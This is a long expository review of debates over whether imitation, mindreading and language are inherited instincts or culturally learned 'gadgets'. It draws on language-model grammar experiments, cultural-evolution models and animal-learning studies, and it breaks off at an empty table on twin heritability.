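Suppose adults use a sentence to mean "neither", but a child at first takes it to mean "not both". Whenever the adults' meaning is true, the child's is too, so hearing adults use the sentence truthfully can't reveal her mistake. Nativists conclude that something inherited must lead children to the right meaning.

A general learner could instead notice how adults never use the sentence. If adults meant "not both", they would sometimes say it about a person who had ordered only one of the dishes. If, for illustration, they said it equally often in each of the three situations that make it true, the chance that five uses in a row would all be about people who had ordered neither dish would be (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. If adults meant "neither", this would be certain, so after five such uses a learner who began with no preference would favour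 "neither" by 243 to 1.

To do this, the learner must hear enough sentences of this type, find out what people ordered, and track how often each situation occurs. It must also group words into phrases. In "The man who did not pay ordered pasta or sushi", the word "not" again comes before "or", but the man did order something. A learner who relied on word order alone would get one of the two sentences wrong. The main disagreement is therefore about whether a general learner would come to use rules about phrases when rules about word order fit most of what it hears.

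### Grammar learned from text

Language models are general learners in that their designers do not build in nouns, clauses or rules for forming questions. They still learn to use phrase structure. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point to experiments in which researchers found traces of phrase structure in the models' internal activity and changed the output by altering that activity. They also describe how the learning task affects which rule a model learns. Earlier networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule about word order, but later models trained on the same data with a more realistic objective learned the rule about phrases.

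The best language models now handle constructions that nativists long used as examples. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on nine types of sentence pair, and it preferred the grammatical sentence more than 90% of the time for every type. Text can therefore hold enough information for a general learner to acquire these rules. But Chomsky's argument was about the language a child hears, which is perhaps 50 million words by the age of five. Developers typically train large models on trillions of words, and even one trillion is 20,000 times what the child has heard.

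### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best entries with related experiments. The usual test contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while the combined judgements of 20 people scored 96%.

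Most of those sentences are fairly ordinary. Yang and colleagues concentrated on four rules for which children seem to hear little or no direct evidence, and they deleted any such evidence from the training text. For the rule about forming questions, they removed sentences like "Will the man who did read the book leave?", which show that the word to move to the front is not always the first auxiliary verb. The last column of the table shows the original GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on 40 gigabytes of unfiltered text.

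| Ungrammatical example | Age at which children learn the rule | 10 million words | 50 million words | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the man who read the book will leave? | 3 to 5 | 56% | 54% | 79% |
| Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 3 to 6 | 68% | 72% | 95% |
| The boy said the girl likes himself. | 3 to 6 | 53% | 65% | 78% |
| Who do you wanna laugh? | 3 to 4 | 78% | 85% | 44% |

The models did better than chance on all four rules, and Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that knowing such rules requires innate syntax. This evidence is persuasive for the second and fourth rules but much less so for questions, where the models were wrong almost half the time and did not improve with more text. GPT-2 probably failed on "wanna" because the word is rare in writing.

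Putting the deleted sentences back made no consistent difference. Yang and colleagues then gave the models three biases: practice on an artificial language of nested brackets, attention guided by the grammatical structure of each sentence, and a preference for recent words that faded during training. These improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four rules. Children's advantage may therefore come from something other than the biases researchers have tried so far, and that something may or may not be specific to language.

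Comparisons between language models and children can be unfair in either direction. Models often go through the same text up to ten times, and much of that text comes from books, subtitles or encyclopaedias. But children learn from several senses at once, as Shah and Varma (2025) point out in *The potential*, while a model trained only on text does not. Sight cannot be essential, though, because blind children learn language too.

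The type of text also has less effect than expected. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million words of speech to and by children did no better on the standard test than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. They suggest that models and children learn in different ways. Yang and colleagues found more mixed results with 10 million words. Models trained on child-like text scored 78% on "wanna", compared with 26% for Wikipedia models, but 56% on questions, compared with 61%.

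Bazin and colleagues rightly conclude that these results neither refute Chomsky's argument nor prove that Universal Grammar exists. If a model learned all four rules from 50 million words, that would show that a child's input can hold enough information for a general learner, but not that children use the information in the same way. Failure shows only that one kind of learner could not learn all the rules from one kind of text. A different general learner, or one that could also see what people were talking about, might succeed.

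### Languages that no one speaks

Chomsky and others also object that if a language model can learn languages no human could, its success with human languages is weak evidence about people. To test whether models learn such languages as easily, researchers scramble a real language by a fixed rule, such as reversing every sentence, and train one copy of a model on the original and another on the scrambled version. They compare the copies' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 20 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. When the scrambling can be undone exactly, both versions contain the same information and an ideal learner would eventually predict them equally well, so any lasting difference comes from the model's own biases.

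In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues reported that GPT-2 learned English more easily than every scrambled version they tried. Later results conflict. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, repeated the test with 12 languages and found that each real language was easier for the model than all its scrambled versions, except Italian, which was no harder with each pair of neighbouring words swapped. Across languages, however, real ones were not always easier than scrambled ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for the model than English with its words shuffled in groups of three.

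In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) made 54 comparisons between real and altered versions of nine languages. The real version was easier for the model to learn in only 28, about what chance would give. When whole sentences were reversed, the real version was no easier in seven of the nine languages. But *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 model's prediction error was more than twice as high for reversed sentences as for natural ones. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that technical choices, such as how they divided text into units and scheduled the training, might explain why their results differ from earlier work. They add that a good measure of how easy a language is to learn should not depend on such details, which is a fair criticism of the results on both sides.

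Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that even the positive results show little. Models have the most trouble with random shuffles, which would be hard for almost any learner, but they learn several impossible languages that are more orderly almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a model can be informative without sharing every human limit. They also question whether the limits are so firm in people, citing a 2003 experiment in which participants learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment to argue the opposite, because the participants' brains processed the two versions differently.

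Language models and people may share a bias towards languages in which nearby words help to predict one another. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) built artificial languages in which the most recent symbols did not help to predict the next one, so the model had to use earlier symbols. GPT-2 eventually predicted all of these languages almost perfectly, but it generally learned more slowly when the useful information was further back.

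This kind of bias fits Christiansen and Chater's theory better than an absolute limit would. Ziv and colleagues suggest that small differences in difficulty could grow as each generation learns from the last. Suppose a community uses two ways of forming questions equally often, and the frequency of the harder one relative to the easier one falls by 5% each generation. After 50 generations, the harder one's share will have fallen from 50% to about 7%. A language could therefore lose forms that people are able to learn. The theory is about languages adapting to human learners, though, so it requires people to have such biases, not just GPT-2.

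Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, recommend using language models to find out which biases help with language, since raising children on impossible languages would be unethical. Futrell and Mahowald think the results so far favour biases that are softer and more general than Universal Grammar, but they stress that such biases could still be innate. Heyes would therefore have more to show even if Universal Grammar were clearly refuted, because a child might inherit a bias that helps with language without inheriting any grammar.

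### Language as a source of other gadgets

The cognitive scientist Peter Ford Dominey accepts that general mechanisms can build language. In his model, a system for learning sequences of movements also learns to match sentence patterns to meanings, using clues such as word order and grammatical endings. But he titled his commentary on Heyes's précis "Language is not a gadget" because he thinks listing language beside imitation and mindreading hides its role as the main channel through which culture builds minds.

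Dominey argues that language can describe causes no one can see. For example, when a child asks for a glass she can't reach, an adult might hand it to her and then say, "I gave you the glass because you wanted it." The sentence connects an action to an invisible mental state. Once the child has learned the pattern, she can apply it to new cases, such as someone teaching her maths because she wanted to learn. Language also lets people name new ideas, such as a right angle or a square root, and build further ideas from them.

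Heyes largely agrees, calling language a very special gadget that makes many others possible once a child has even a little of it. But she doesn't think every gadget needs it. In her model, imitation can start with mirrors and games, and verbal instruction is of limited help in learning to make a facial gesture or a stone tool.

Dominey's argument is about what language does, so it does not count against the claim that cultural selection shaped language. But it implies that gadgets depend on one another. Some Nicaraguan signers passed false-belief tests only after learning signs for thinking, which is consistent with this dependence. A community that lost its language would probably lose much of its mindreading too.

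## Cultural selection of ways of thinking

Heyes uses cultural selection to explain why imitation, mindreading and language would work as well as they do if people get them from one another. In her account, better versions of these abilities spread because more people learn them. She takes the idea from dual-inheritance theory, which studies human evolution as the interaction of genetic and cultural inheritance, but she applies it to mechanisms that most dual-inheritance theorists consider genetic.

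### Two inheritance systems

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out much of the theory's mathematics in the 1980s, and Joseph Henrich later brought it to a wide audience. People inherit genes only from their parents, but they can learn from anyone. Genetic and cultural inheritance also affect each other. For example, dairy farming spread through learning and then favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood.

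Heyes (2020) illustrates cultural selection with people who make a new canoe by copying an old one. A canoe that sinks can't be copied, so seaworthy designs become more common whether or not the builders understand them. Morin thinks such examples underrate the builders, who never try making canoes out of stone or with a hole in the middle. Both selection and insight probably shaped real canoes.

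Learners can often do better than copying someone at random, and dual-inheritance theorists call their shortcuts learning biases. Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people whom others respect, which helps when skill is hard to judge directly. Conformity is a tendency to copy the majority, and it has a precise meaning in the theory's models. Suppose each learner observes three people. If two of them use a certain knot, an unbiased learner adopts it with probability 2/3, but a conformist does so with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one of them uses it, the conformist's probability is 1/3 − D/3. Averaging over all possible trios gives

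p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here *p* is the proportion of people who use the knot now, p′ is the proportion among the next set of learners, and D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. If 60% use the knot and D is 0.3, the increase is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0144, so the proportion rises to about 61.4%. After ten rounds it reaches about 83%. In a group that starts at 40%, the same bias lowers the proportion to about 17% after ten rounds.

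The equation contains no term for how good the knot is. Conformity therefore makes people within a group more alike and can make groups differ more, even when neither group's knot is better. Those differences matter for theories in which groups compete.

### Genetic adaptations, cultural products or neither

Most dual-inheritance theorists think genetic evolution adapted the human mind for culture. Scott-Phillips collects statements of this view, including Richerson and Boyd's reference to brains "shaped by natural selection to learn and manage culture". Heyes instead thinks culture produced the distinctively human cognitive mechanisms.

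Scott-Phillips and Morin reject both positions. They think ordinary social abilities, above all communication, are enough to spread culture without any mechanism specialised for the purpose. Scott-Phillips compares culture with disease, which spreads through human bodies even though bodies did not evolve to transmit viruses. Morin adds that people use language and mindreading mostly for immediate purposes, so the claim that these abilities were selected for passing on traditions needs special evidence. Heyes replies that she never thought cultural inheritance was the only function of these abilities.

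Models of learning biases can't show where a bias comes from, because they describe what learners do and not how their minds do it. Conformity of D = 0.3 could come from a genetic bias, from a rule that parents teach, or from noticing common things more often. Scott-Phillips offers some relevant evidence, which is that people tend not to be very sensitive to whether the members of a majority reached their views independently. A majority is informative only if they did, since three friends who read the same newspaper amount to one source. This insensitivity would be equally surprising whether genes or cultural selection had tuned the mind to learn from large populations.

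### Choosing whom to learn from

Heyes's own case against genetic learning biases concerns selective social learning, in which the influence of others depends on who they are or on the circumstances. Many animals learn selectively, and Heyes thinks they mostly do so with the same associative learning they use when learning alone. She notes that birds and primates that do well on tests of social learning also tend to do well on tests of individual learning. The selectivity comes from attention. An animal that watches one companion more than another learns more from that companion, without first learning from both and then deciding which to trust.

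From about age four or five, people can also follow explicit rules about whom to trust, such as "copy the boat builder with the biggest fleet". Heyes calls these rules metacognitive because they involve thinking about thinking, in this case about who knows what. She considers them the distinctively human part of selective social learning.

Her main example is a 2014 experiment on taking advice by Andreea Diaconescu and colleagues. People chose between two options after an adviser recommended one, and the adviser's incentives sometimes favoured helping them and sometimes misleading them. They followed the advice more when they believed the adviser meant to help, and they could state this belief. When the experimenters told them that the advisers did not know which option they were recommending, the adviser's incentives no longer affected their choices. A habit of following whatever advice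 had worked before would not explain why this information mattered so much. Heyes concludes that people were applying a rule such as "copy when the model intends to help".

The experiment shows that adults reason about advisers but not where they got the rule, so Heyes relies on differences between cultures for that. Fijians are less inclined to seek advice from people with more education, but this is weak evidence because an inherited prestige bias could also lead people to different advisers in cultures that respect different things. Alex Mesoudi and colleagues reported stronger evidence in 2015. People in mainland China copied more than people in Britain, and their copying depended less on uncertainty. People in Hong Kong and Chinese immigrants in Britain resembled the British participants, which makes a genetic explanation unlikely and supports the claim that people learn when to copy.

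In their commentary on Heyes's précis, Rathkopf and Dennett doubt her neat division between simple social learners, which she compares to planets obeying Newton's laws without knowing them, and rule-followers, which she compares to cooks with a recipe. They expect many cases in between. In one experiment they cite, five-year-olds copied only high-status adults when solving a puzzle box. Heyes treats this as simple associative learning, although it looks like a judgement about people. "Copy digital natives", one of her examples of a metacognitive rule, could equally be a plain rule about which app to download. Monkeys also complicate the division because they bet more on judgements they are likely to get right, which seems to involve at least some awareness of their own knowledge.

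Heyes accepts that there must be intermediate forms but asks for descriptions precise enough to test. She also has a test for animals that cannot state a rule, which answers Andrew Whiten's complaint that "explicit" seems to mean no more than "put into words". Researchers would train an animal to bet on its own decisions, then reverse the rewards so that it gains by betting after decisions that are probably wrong. Heyes and her colleagues predict that only an animal with explicit metacognition could learn the reversal.

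### How cultural evolution could have started

Rathkopf and Dennett also notice an apparent circle. In Heyes's account, cultural evolution requires faithful transmission, faithful transmission requires careful selection of whom to copy, and careful selection requires explicit rules. But those rules are products of cultural evolution. Rathkopf and Dennett suggest that an earlier, noisier kind of cultural evolution could have produced the first rough versions of the rules.

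Jonathan Birch and Heyes develop a solution of this kind in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*. Their account starts with the social learning that early humans shared with other animals. Children learned useful skills from their parents, and the skills spread because people who had them raised more children. This slow process also shaped what learners paid attention to. Later, explicit judgements about whom to copy let learners copy one expert closely instead of blending the methods of several people. Skills could then spread by attracting learners, which is much faster than spreading through larger families, and specialised mechanisms such as imitation and mindreading could evolve.

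Birch and Heyes's sequence avoids the circularity because each step requires only what came before it. They offer it as a coherent and plausible hypothesis, not a confirmed history.

### Selection among mechanisms

To explain how selection could act on a mechanism, Heyes imagines two versions of the ability to imitate, M and M′. People with M′ have more learned links between seeing a whole-body movement and making it, so they are better at copying dances, stalking and spear-throwing.

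Suppose that 40 people in a group of 100 have M′ and the other 60 have M. Each person with M′ attracts 1.5 learners on average and each person with M attracts one, so the next generation contains 60 learners taught by people with M′ and 60 taught by people with M. Suppose also that anyone who fails to acquire M′ ends up with M, and that nobody learns M′ from a person with M.

| Learners who acquire M′ successfully | New learners with M′ | New learners with M | New share of M′ | Share at which M′ settles |
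|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 54 | 66 | 45% | 70% |
| 80% | 48 | 72 | 40% | 40% |

At 80%, failures to learn M′ exactly cancel its advantage in attracting learners. The last column comes from the formula (*fw* − 1)/(*w* − 1), where *f* is the proportion of learners who succeed and *w* is the number of learners a person with M′ attracts for each one attracted by a person with M. With *f* = 0.9 and *w* = 1.5, this gives 0.35/0.5, or 70%. With the same *w*, M′ dies out if two thirds of learners or fewer succeed, even though people who have it still attract more learners.

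In this model the final share of M′ can't exceed the proportion of learners who succeed, however many learners each expert attracts. Heyes therefore needs reliable transmission to explain mechanisms that nearly everyone has. No single lesson has to be reliable, though, because children hear the same kinds of stories and play the same games many times, with parents, other adults and friends. If a child has three independent chances to acquire M′, each with a 60% probability of success, the probability of acquiring it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Morin argues that repetition can stabilise a tradition even when each act of transmission is poor. Repetition helps less if the child's teachers have different versions, since the child may blend them.

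The philosopher Andrew Buskell raises a more basic difficulty. Heyes separates mechanisms from the information they process, but if information from other people is only material for a mechanism, it is unclear how it could build one. Buskell answers this in *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* (2020) with the example of mental abacus calculation. Each column of a Japanese abacus has four beads worth one unit and one bead worth five, so a 7 is one five-bead and two unit beads. After long practice, students can calculate without the abacus by moving imagined beads, and the arrangement of the beads has become part of how they calculate. A learner can therefore take in an organised practice as information and gain a new procedure for processing other information.

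Selection also requires mechanisms to vary, and memory may offer an example. In their commentary on Heyes's précis, the psychologists Rita Anne McNamara and Tia Neha report that Māori adults' earliest memories date from an average age of about two and a half, about two years earlier than those of New Zealanders of European and Asian descent. McNamara and Neha suggest that the difference comes partly from the importance of the past in Māori culture, where families go over significant events repeatedly with their children. Cultural selection could act on this sort of variation. But researchers would still have to show that people with one kind of memory attract more learners because of it, and nobody has measured *f* or *w* for any of Heyes's main gadgets.

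### Selection among groups

Heyes thinks much of the selection happened through competition between groups, in which a group with a useful mechanism may either gain more members or produce more new groups.

Suppose groups X and Y each have 100 members, and 20% of X and 60% of Y have M′, so 40% of people have it overall. If Y grows to 150 members with the same mix while X stays the same size, 110 of the 250 people have M′, or 44%. If Y instead founds a new group of 100 with the same mix, 140 of the 300 people have M′, or about 47%. In both cases M′ spreads even though nobody with M′ attracts more learners than other members of their group.

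Paul Smaldino and Michael Spivey object that M′ would spread without group selection in Heyes's example because, as they read it, people with M′ always do better than people with M. Group selection matters when the interests of individuals and groups conflict. Altruists, for instance, may lose out to free riders within every group while groups with many altruists outgrow the rest. It also matters when a trait is useful only once it is common. The first person who can dance in perfect time gains little until others can too, and Heyes does not explain how M′ would spread while it was still rare. She concedes that she wrote relatively little in her book about how such selection would unfold, and hopes that modellers will take up the question.

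Morin uses the history of writing to argue that known gadgets did not spread this way. At most four civilisations invented writing independently. Three, in Egypt, Mesopotamia and Central America, have disappeared, while something like the original Chinese civilisation survives. Yet most people who can read today don't speak Chinese, and alphabets descended from Egyptian writing spread despite the fall of Egypt. Literacy passed from one society to another, usually through small minorities within each. Morin doubts that ancient groups were more closed, because people married across group boundaries and exchanged ideas as they did so.

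In her reply, Heyes doubts that modern history reflects ancient conditions, but she also accepts a broader definition of group selection that includes groups copying one another. Morin had warned that this would make the idea meaningless. He has a point about the name, since the broader process does not depend on some groups growing and others dying out. But Heyes could give up group selection and keep cultural selection, which requires only that better mechanisms attract more learners.

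### The argument by elimination

Heyes argues by elimination because there is no direct record of how imitation or mindreading spread. She recognises three possible explanations for why these mechanisms work reasonably well: genetic selection, deliberate design and cultural selection. She thinks the evidence from cognitive science counts against genetic selection as the main cause. Nobody designed imitation or mindreading, so cultural selection is the remaining explanation.

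The psychologist Marco Del Giudice thinks Heyes dismisses genes too quickly. She had written that two-year-old identical twins were no more alike in imitation than fraternal twins, but the study she cited put the heritability of imitation at 30%, and another put it at 45%. Heyes acknowledged the mistake but said that her case rested on experiments rather than twin studies. Heritability measures how much genes account for differences between people, which may have little to do with how an ability arose. Del Giudice himself gives the example of chess, a cultural invention for which both interest and aptitude are 40% to 50% heritable. The case against genes therefore depends on the evidence about each mechanism, which is strong for reading, weaker for imitation and mindreading, and still disputed for language.

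Deliberate design is harder to rule out than Heyes suggests. Morin points out that a few people typically devise a writing system, and that discoveries such as radioactivity also came from a few people. Heyes answers that these are things people think about, not mechanisms they think with. She knows of no one who has tried to design an education in imitation or mindreading, and says she would give design a larger role if such programmes existed and worked. The 2003 experiment in which adults improved three-year-olds' understanding of false beliefs was a small programme of this kind. It is far too recent to explain how mindreading arose, but it shows that people can deliberately build up such an ability. People also learn mental abacus calculation, which Heyes accepts as a gadget, through organised courses.

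The list of three explanations also omits transformation, a process Morin describes in which learners tend to change what they learn in the same direction. Suppose again that 40 people in 100 have M′, but that everyone now attracts exactly one learner. If M′ is easier to acquire, so that a tenth of those learning from people with M end up with M′ instead, its share rises to 46% without any selection. In a real case, when young male zebra finches learned from a male raised in isolation, they altered his abnormal song, and within a few generations the birds sang much like wild ones.

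General learning can also produce a good fit by itself. In Heyes's own account, infants learn to follow gaze because doing so is rewarded, without anyone selecting a better version and passing it on. Powell's view that ordinary sociability could rebuild imitation in every generation implies the same. Heyes could reply that genetic selection shaped the general learning involved, but cultural selection would still explain nothing in these cases.

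The argument by elimination therefore makes cultural selection a reasonable hypothesis but doesn't establish it. Rarer gadgets, such as mental abacus calculation, may offer more direct evidence. Researchers could follow several ways of teaching it, measure which makes pupils best at calculating, and check whether that method gains pupils because of its results. They could also check whether teachers deliberately improve the method.

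### How quickly could gadgets change?

Heyes expects gadgets to evolve quickly. She thinks genes would be too slow to keep up with changes in a community's gestures, rituals and tools, and in which members know what. She uses this to explain why selection has not turned gadgets into instincts through genetic assimilation.

The philosopher Rachael Brown disagrees in *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, which compares the bow and arrow with the human forearm. Both have many parts that must work together. But a better bow can spread through a population within a generation, because people can learn from anyone, while a better forearm passes only from parents to children. Bow-makers can also see a problem and try to fix it, whereas genetic mutations arise whether or not they would help. This matters because most random changes to a complex object are useless or harmful. Changing the size of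 a car's headrest makes little difference, but lengthening one axle could make the car impossible to drive.

Brown accepts that people could inherit gadgets culturally, but argues that gadgets would evolve more like forearms than like tools. Because gadgets are closely integrated with the rest of the mind and body, and people poorly understand how they work, useful changes should be rare and small. This objection is especially awkward for Heyes because she denies that anyone designed imitation or mindreading, which leaves less reason to expect them to improve as quickly as tools that people design.

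Brown does not consider this a refutation, since the main evidence for gadgets comes from development. The objection also applies to some gadgets more than others. After one conversation, a person can replace an explicit rule about whom to trust without disturbing much else, but changing how people represent beliefs would affect their conversation, teaching and moral judgements all at once.

### Evidence from stone tools

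Archaeology provides some evidence of when distinctively human mechanisms began to evolve culturally. Heyes suggests this began about 250,000 years ago, when changes in climate altered the size and distribution of human populations. She builds on the collective intelligence hypothesis that larger and better-connected populations can sustain more complex technology.

In a 2009 model by Adam Powell and colleagues, skills decline when learners copy experts imperfectly, but a larger population is more likely to contain someone good enough to make up for the losses. Pain writes in *Cognitive Archaeology Meets Cultural Evolutionary Psychology* that such models usually assume people already had modern minds and lacked only a large enough population. Heyes thinks population change also allowed new mental mechanisms to develop.

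Pain doubts that simple social learning could have supported the most demanding stone tools made before then. James Cole infers from stone tools that even early members of the human genus could think about other people's thoughts. Dietrich Stout and colleagues scanned the brains of three modern expert toolmakers and found that making sophisticated late Acheulean handaxes activated language-related areas more than making simpler tools did. Shelby Putt and colleagues later found that one of these areas was active only in people who had learned toolmaking through spoken instruction, so part of the overlap between toolmaking and language may reflect how modern people learn the craft.

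This evidence is suggestive at best. Stone tools are an uncertain guide to what their makers understood about one another, and modern brains may differ from those of earlier species. The proposed dates also differ. Claudio Tennie, another commentator on Heyes's précis, argues that imitation evolved only about 500,000 years ago, later than Cole's date for mindreading but still well before Heyes's proposed turning point.

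Pain recommends that Heyes replace her turning point with gradual change over a much longer period. But he notes that cultural evolution is normally fast, so this account would have to explain why these mechanisms took so long to build. Brown's argument may explain this, since culture would change mental mechanisms slowly if they are hard to improve without disrupting everything connected to them. A gradual history would therefore fit the idea of cultural inheritance, but it would weaken Heyes's explanation of why genes did not take over.

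## Whether instinct or gadget is a real choice

If imitation and mindreading developed culturally over hundreds of thousands of years, genes had time to adapt to them. Several of Heyes's critics argue that an ability can depend on learning and still owe much of its form to genetic selection. On their view, evidence that children learn to imitate or read minds doesn't establish that these abilities are gadgets.

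Birdsong is a clear example. A young swamp sparrow has to hear adult song before it can sing normally. In the 1970s the ethologists Peter Marler and Susan Peters raised swamp sparrows in a laboratory and played them syllables from the songs of their own species and of the related song sparrow. The birds learned only the swamp sparrow syllables. They learned their songs with a system that evolution had biased towards the songs of their own species.

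### Evolved systems that learn

Roige and Carruthers (2019), in *Cognitive instincts versus cognitive gadgets*, object that Heyes contrasts gadgets with instincts that genes specify, while most nativists (people who think much of the mind's structure is innate) have for years claimed something weaker. These nativists think humans inherit partly specified learning systems, each of which develops further by learning about its own subject. For example, an infant might inherit a rough expectation that people have goals, and use it to learn everything else about minds. Such a system would also fit the experiments in which training reversed people's imitation.

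The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber objects to sorting abilities into instincts and gadgets at all, because evolved dispositions and culture shape each other. Some cultural skills serve a biological function. Cuisines vary with local history and ecology but must also suit omnivores with inherited tastes, so Sperber thinks neither label fits cooking. Culture can also exploit a mechanism that evolved for another purpose. Face recognition evolved for real faces, but masks and portraits trigger it too, and people have developed skills for making them.

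Sperber adds that a learning rule can be general in form but specialised in use. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, for example, does not refer to subject matter, but evolution could have given it different learning rates for different kinds of subject matter.

Del Giudice's version concerns learning that evolution has canalised, or channelled towards a particular outcome. Babies prefer sweet tastes to bitter ones from birth, then spend years learning what to eat. Their diets come to differ between cultures, but what they learn is far from random. Del Giudice and his colleagues have proposed that mirror neurons develop in a similar way. If infants inherit a tendency to watch their own moving hands, for example, ordinary associative learning will link the sight of a hand movement with the movement itself in nearly every child.

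### Genetic assimilation and accommodation

Critics also suggest that an ability could have started as a gadget and become more like an instinct. Suppose children once needed 100 paired experiences to learn to copy a gesture, and a mutation reduced this to 80. If learning sooner helped them survive, the mutation would spread, and later mutations could reduce the number further. This process, called genetic assimilation, could in principle continue until the ability needed no experience.

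The biologist Conrad Waddington demonstrated the process in the 1950s with a bodily trait. He exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which caused some to develop wings missing a cross-vein, and he bred from those flies. After more than a dozen generations, some flies developed such wings without any heat.

Genetic accommodation is a broader term for any genetic change that adjusts how a trait develops after the environment has altered that trait, including changes that make it depend more on experience. For example, a genetic change that lengthened childhood might give children more time to be taught. Heyes objects that accepting this idea would leave research on the origins of human cognition without empirical constraints. Her worry is reasonable, because accommodation can increase or decrease the role of learning, so no discovery about learning could count against the general idea, but a claim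 about a particular genetic change could still be tested.

### Prepared learning

Animals often learn some things more easily than others. When this readiness is inherited, psychologists call it preparedness. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water while lights flashed and a noise sounded. Some rats then became sick, and they later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise. Others received electric shocks, and they later avoided the light and noise but not the flavour.

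A difference in how noticeable the cues were can't explain this. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the learning rate is αβ, where α depends only on the cue and β only on the outcome. If rats learn faster about taste than about light when sickness follows, α must be larger for taste. If they learn faster about light when a shock follows, α must be larger for light. These can't both be true, so the learning rate must depend on which cue goes with which outcome.

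In 2002 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki reported an experiment in which fruit flies could lay eggs on either of two fruit-flavoured surfaces, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical. Hours later, the flies chose between the same two flavours without quinine, and the researchers bred from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. From about the 15th of 51 generations, the flies were markedly better at avoiding the flavour that had been bitter. They also did better with flavours that were new to them, so selection had improved their learning in a fairly general way, much as Heyes thinks it did in humans.

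In an experiment published in 2014, Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens produced a more specialised change in how flies learn. In some populations, the pairing of quinine with an odour reliably indicated where to lay eggs, while its pairing with a colour did not. In others, colour was the reliable guide. After 40 generations, flies from populations in which odour had been reliable learned more readily about odour and less readily about colour. This directly supports the critics' main point, because the flies still had to learn but selection had changed what they learned easily.

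Moderate nativism generalises from work of this kind. It holds that genetic assimilation can adapt a mind to a particular subject without eliminating learning, and that certainty, reliability and particular costs favour this.

A simple model shows why these conditions matter. Let *p* be the probability that a fixed, inborn preference leads an animal to the best choice, and *q* the probability that its experience does. Learning is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds *p* by enough to make up for the drawbacks of learning, such as lost time and early mistakes. If *q* is 0.8, an animal should learn when *p* is 0.5 but rely on an inborn preference when *p* is 0.9. Dunlap and Stephens had tested these two factors in an earlier experiment and found that some patterns of change favoured learning while others selected against it.

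### Why gadgets might resist assimilation

Heyes thinks gadgets resist assimilation mainly because culture changes quickly, which in the model means that *p* is low. Mindreading is even harder to assimilate, because the way people think about minds also changes how those minds work. For instance, people who learn that anger builds up unless they express it may handle their anger differently, and others then have to predict their new behaviour.

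This argument works better for what people learn than for how they learn it. Dances change, but a raised arm has looked much the same in every generation. Genes could therefore have helped people link the sight of a raised arm to the muscles that raise it, even if they could never have kept up with the dances. Moderate nativists apply their conditions to imitation and conclude that some inherited preparedness is likely. Similar reasoning applies to learning whom to trust, since it may always be useful to pay attention to successful people, even though the best boat builder changes from year to year.

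An innate head start is useful only if it makes learning much easier, though. Babies who constantly see their own hands and play face-to-face games every day may learn the links between seeing and making a movement so easily that a genetic head start would add little. Plentiful experience would then explain both how children learn to imitate and why the ability did not become innate. This is a better defence of Heyes's position than the speed of cultural change, at least for simple movements.

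Heyes also looked for evidence of assimilation, such as faster learning under natural than unnatural conditions, and found none. This counts somewhat against an inherited head start, but many of the training experiments used adults. Adults have had decades of ordinary experience, so how fast they learn a new link is a poor guide to what they were born with.

### Genetic change at the edges of the mind

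Heyes has since accepted that some once-learned abilities have acquired a genetic basis. In 2020 she, Nick Chater and Dominic Dwyer reviewed research on taste aversion, fear, language and imitation. They argued that such genetic change mostly affects the peripheral cognitive processes that feed information into learning or turn its results into behaviour, which they compared to a computer's scanner and printer. In their view, the central processes of inference stay general.

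The peripheral account fits speech well, since evolution has clearly specialised the human vocal tract. Taste aversion is harder to explain this way, because a stronger signal from the tongue would help rats learn about taste whether sickness or shock followed. To explain why rats link taste with sickness but not with shock, the account also needs a reason why certain inputs pair more easily than others. For example, a taste may linger long enough to overlap with sickness, while a flash is brief and sudden like a shock.

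The proposal brings Heyes closer to her critics. An inherited tendency to watch one's own hands would affect the input to learning. Heyes could therefore call the tendency peripheral, while Del Giudice would call the result canalised learning. They would still disagree if the learning process itself treated matching sights and movements differently from mismatched ones.

### Heritability and twins

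Twin studies estimate genetic influence as heritability, the proportion of the differences between people in a particular population that is associated with genetic differences between them. Heritability does not measure how much of one person's ability comes from genes.

Researchers estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest model, *A* is the heritability, the share of the variation due to genes, and *C* is the share due to surroundings that make twins in the same family alike. The correlation between identical twins is *A* + *C*, and the correlation between fraternal twins is ½*A* + *C*. The difference is ½*A*, so doubling it gives the heritability. The calculation assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal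 twins' in ways that affect the ability.

| Ability and age | Twin pairs | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
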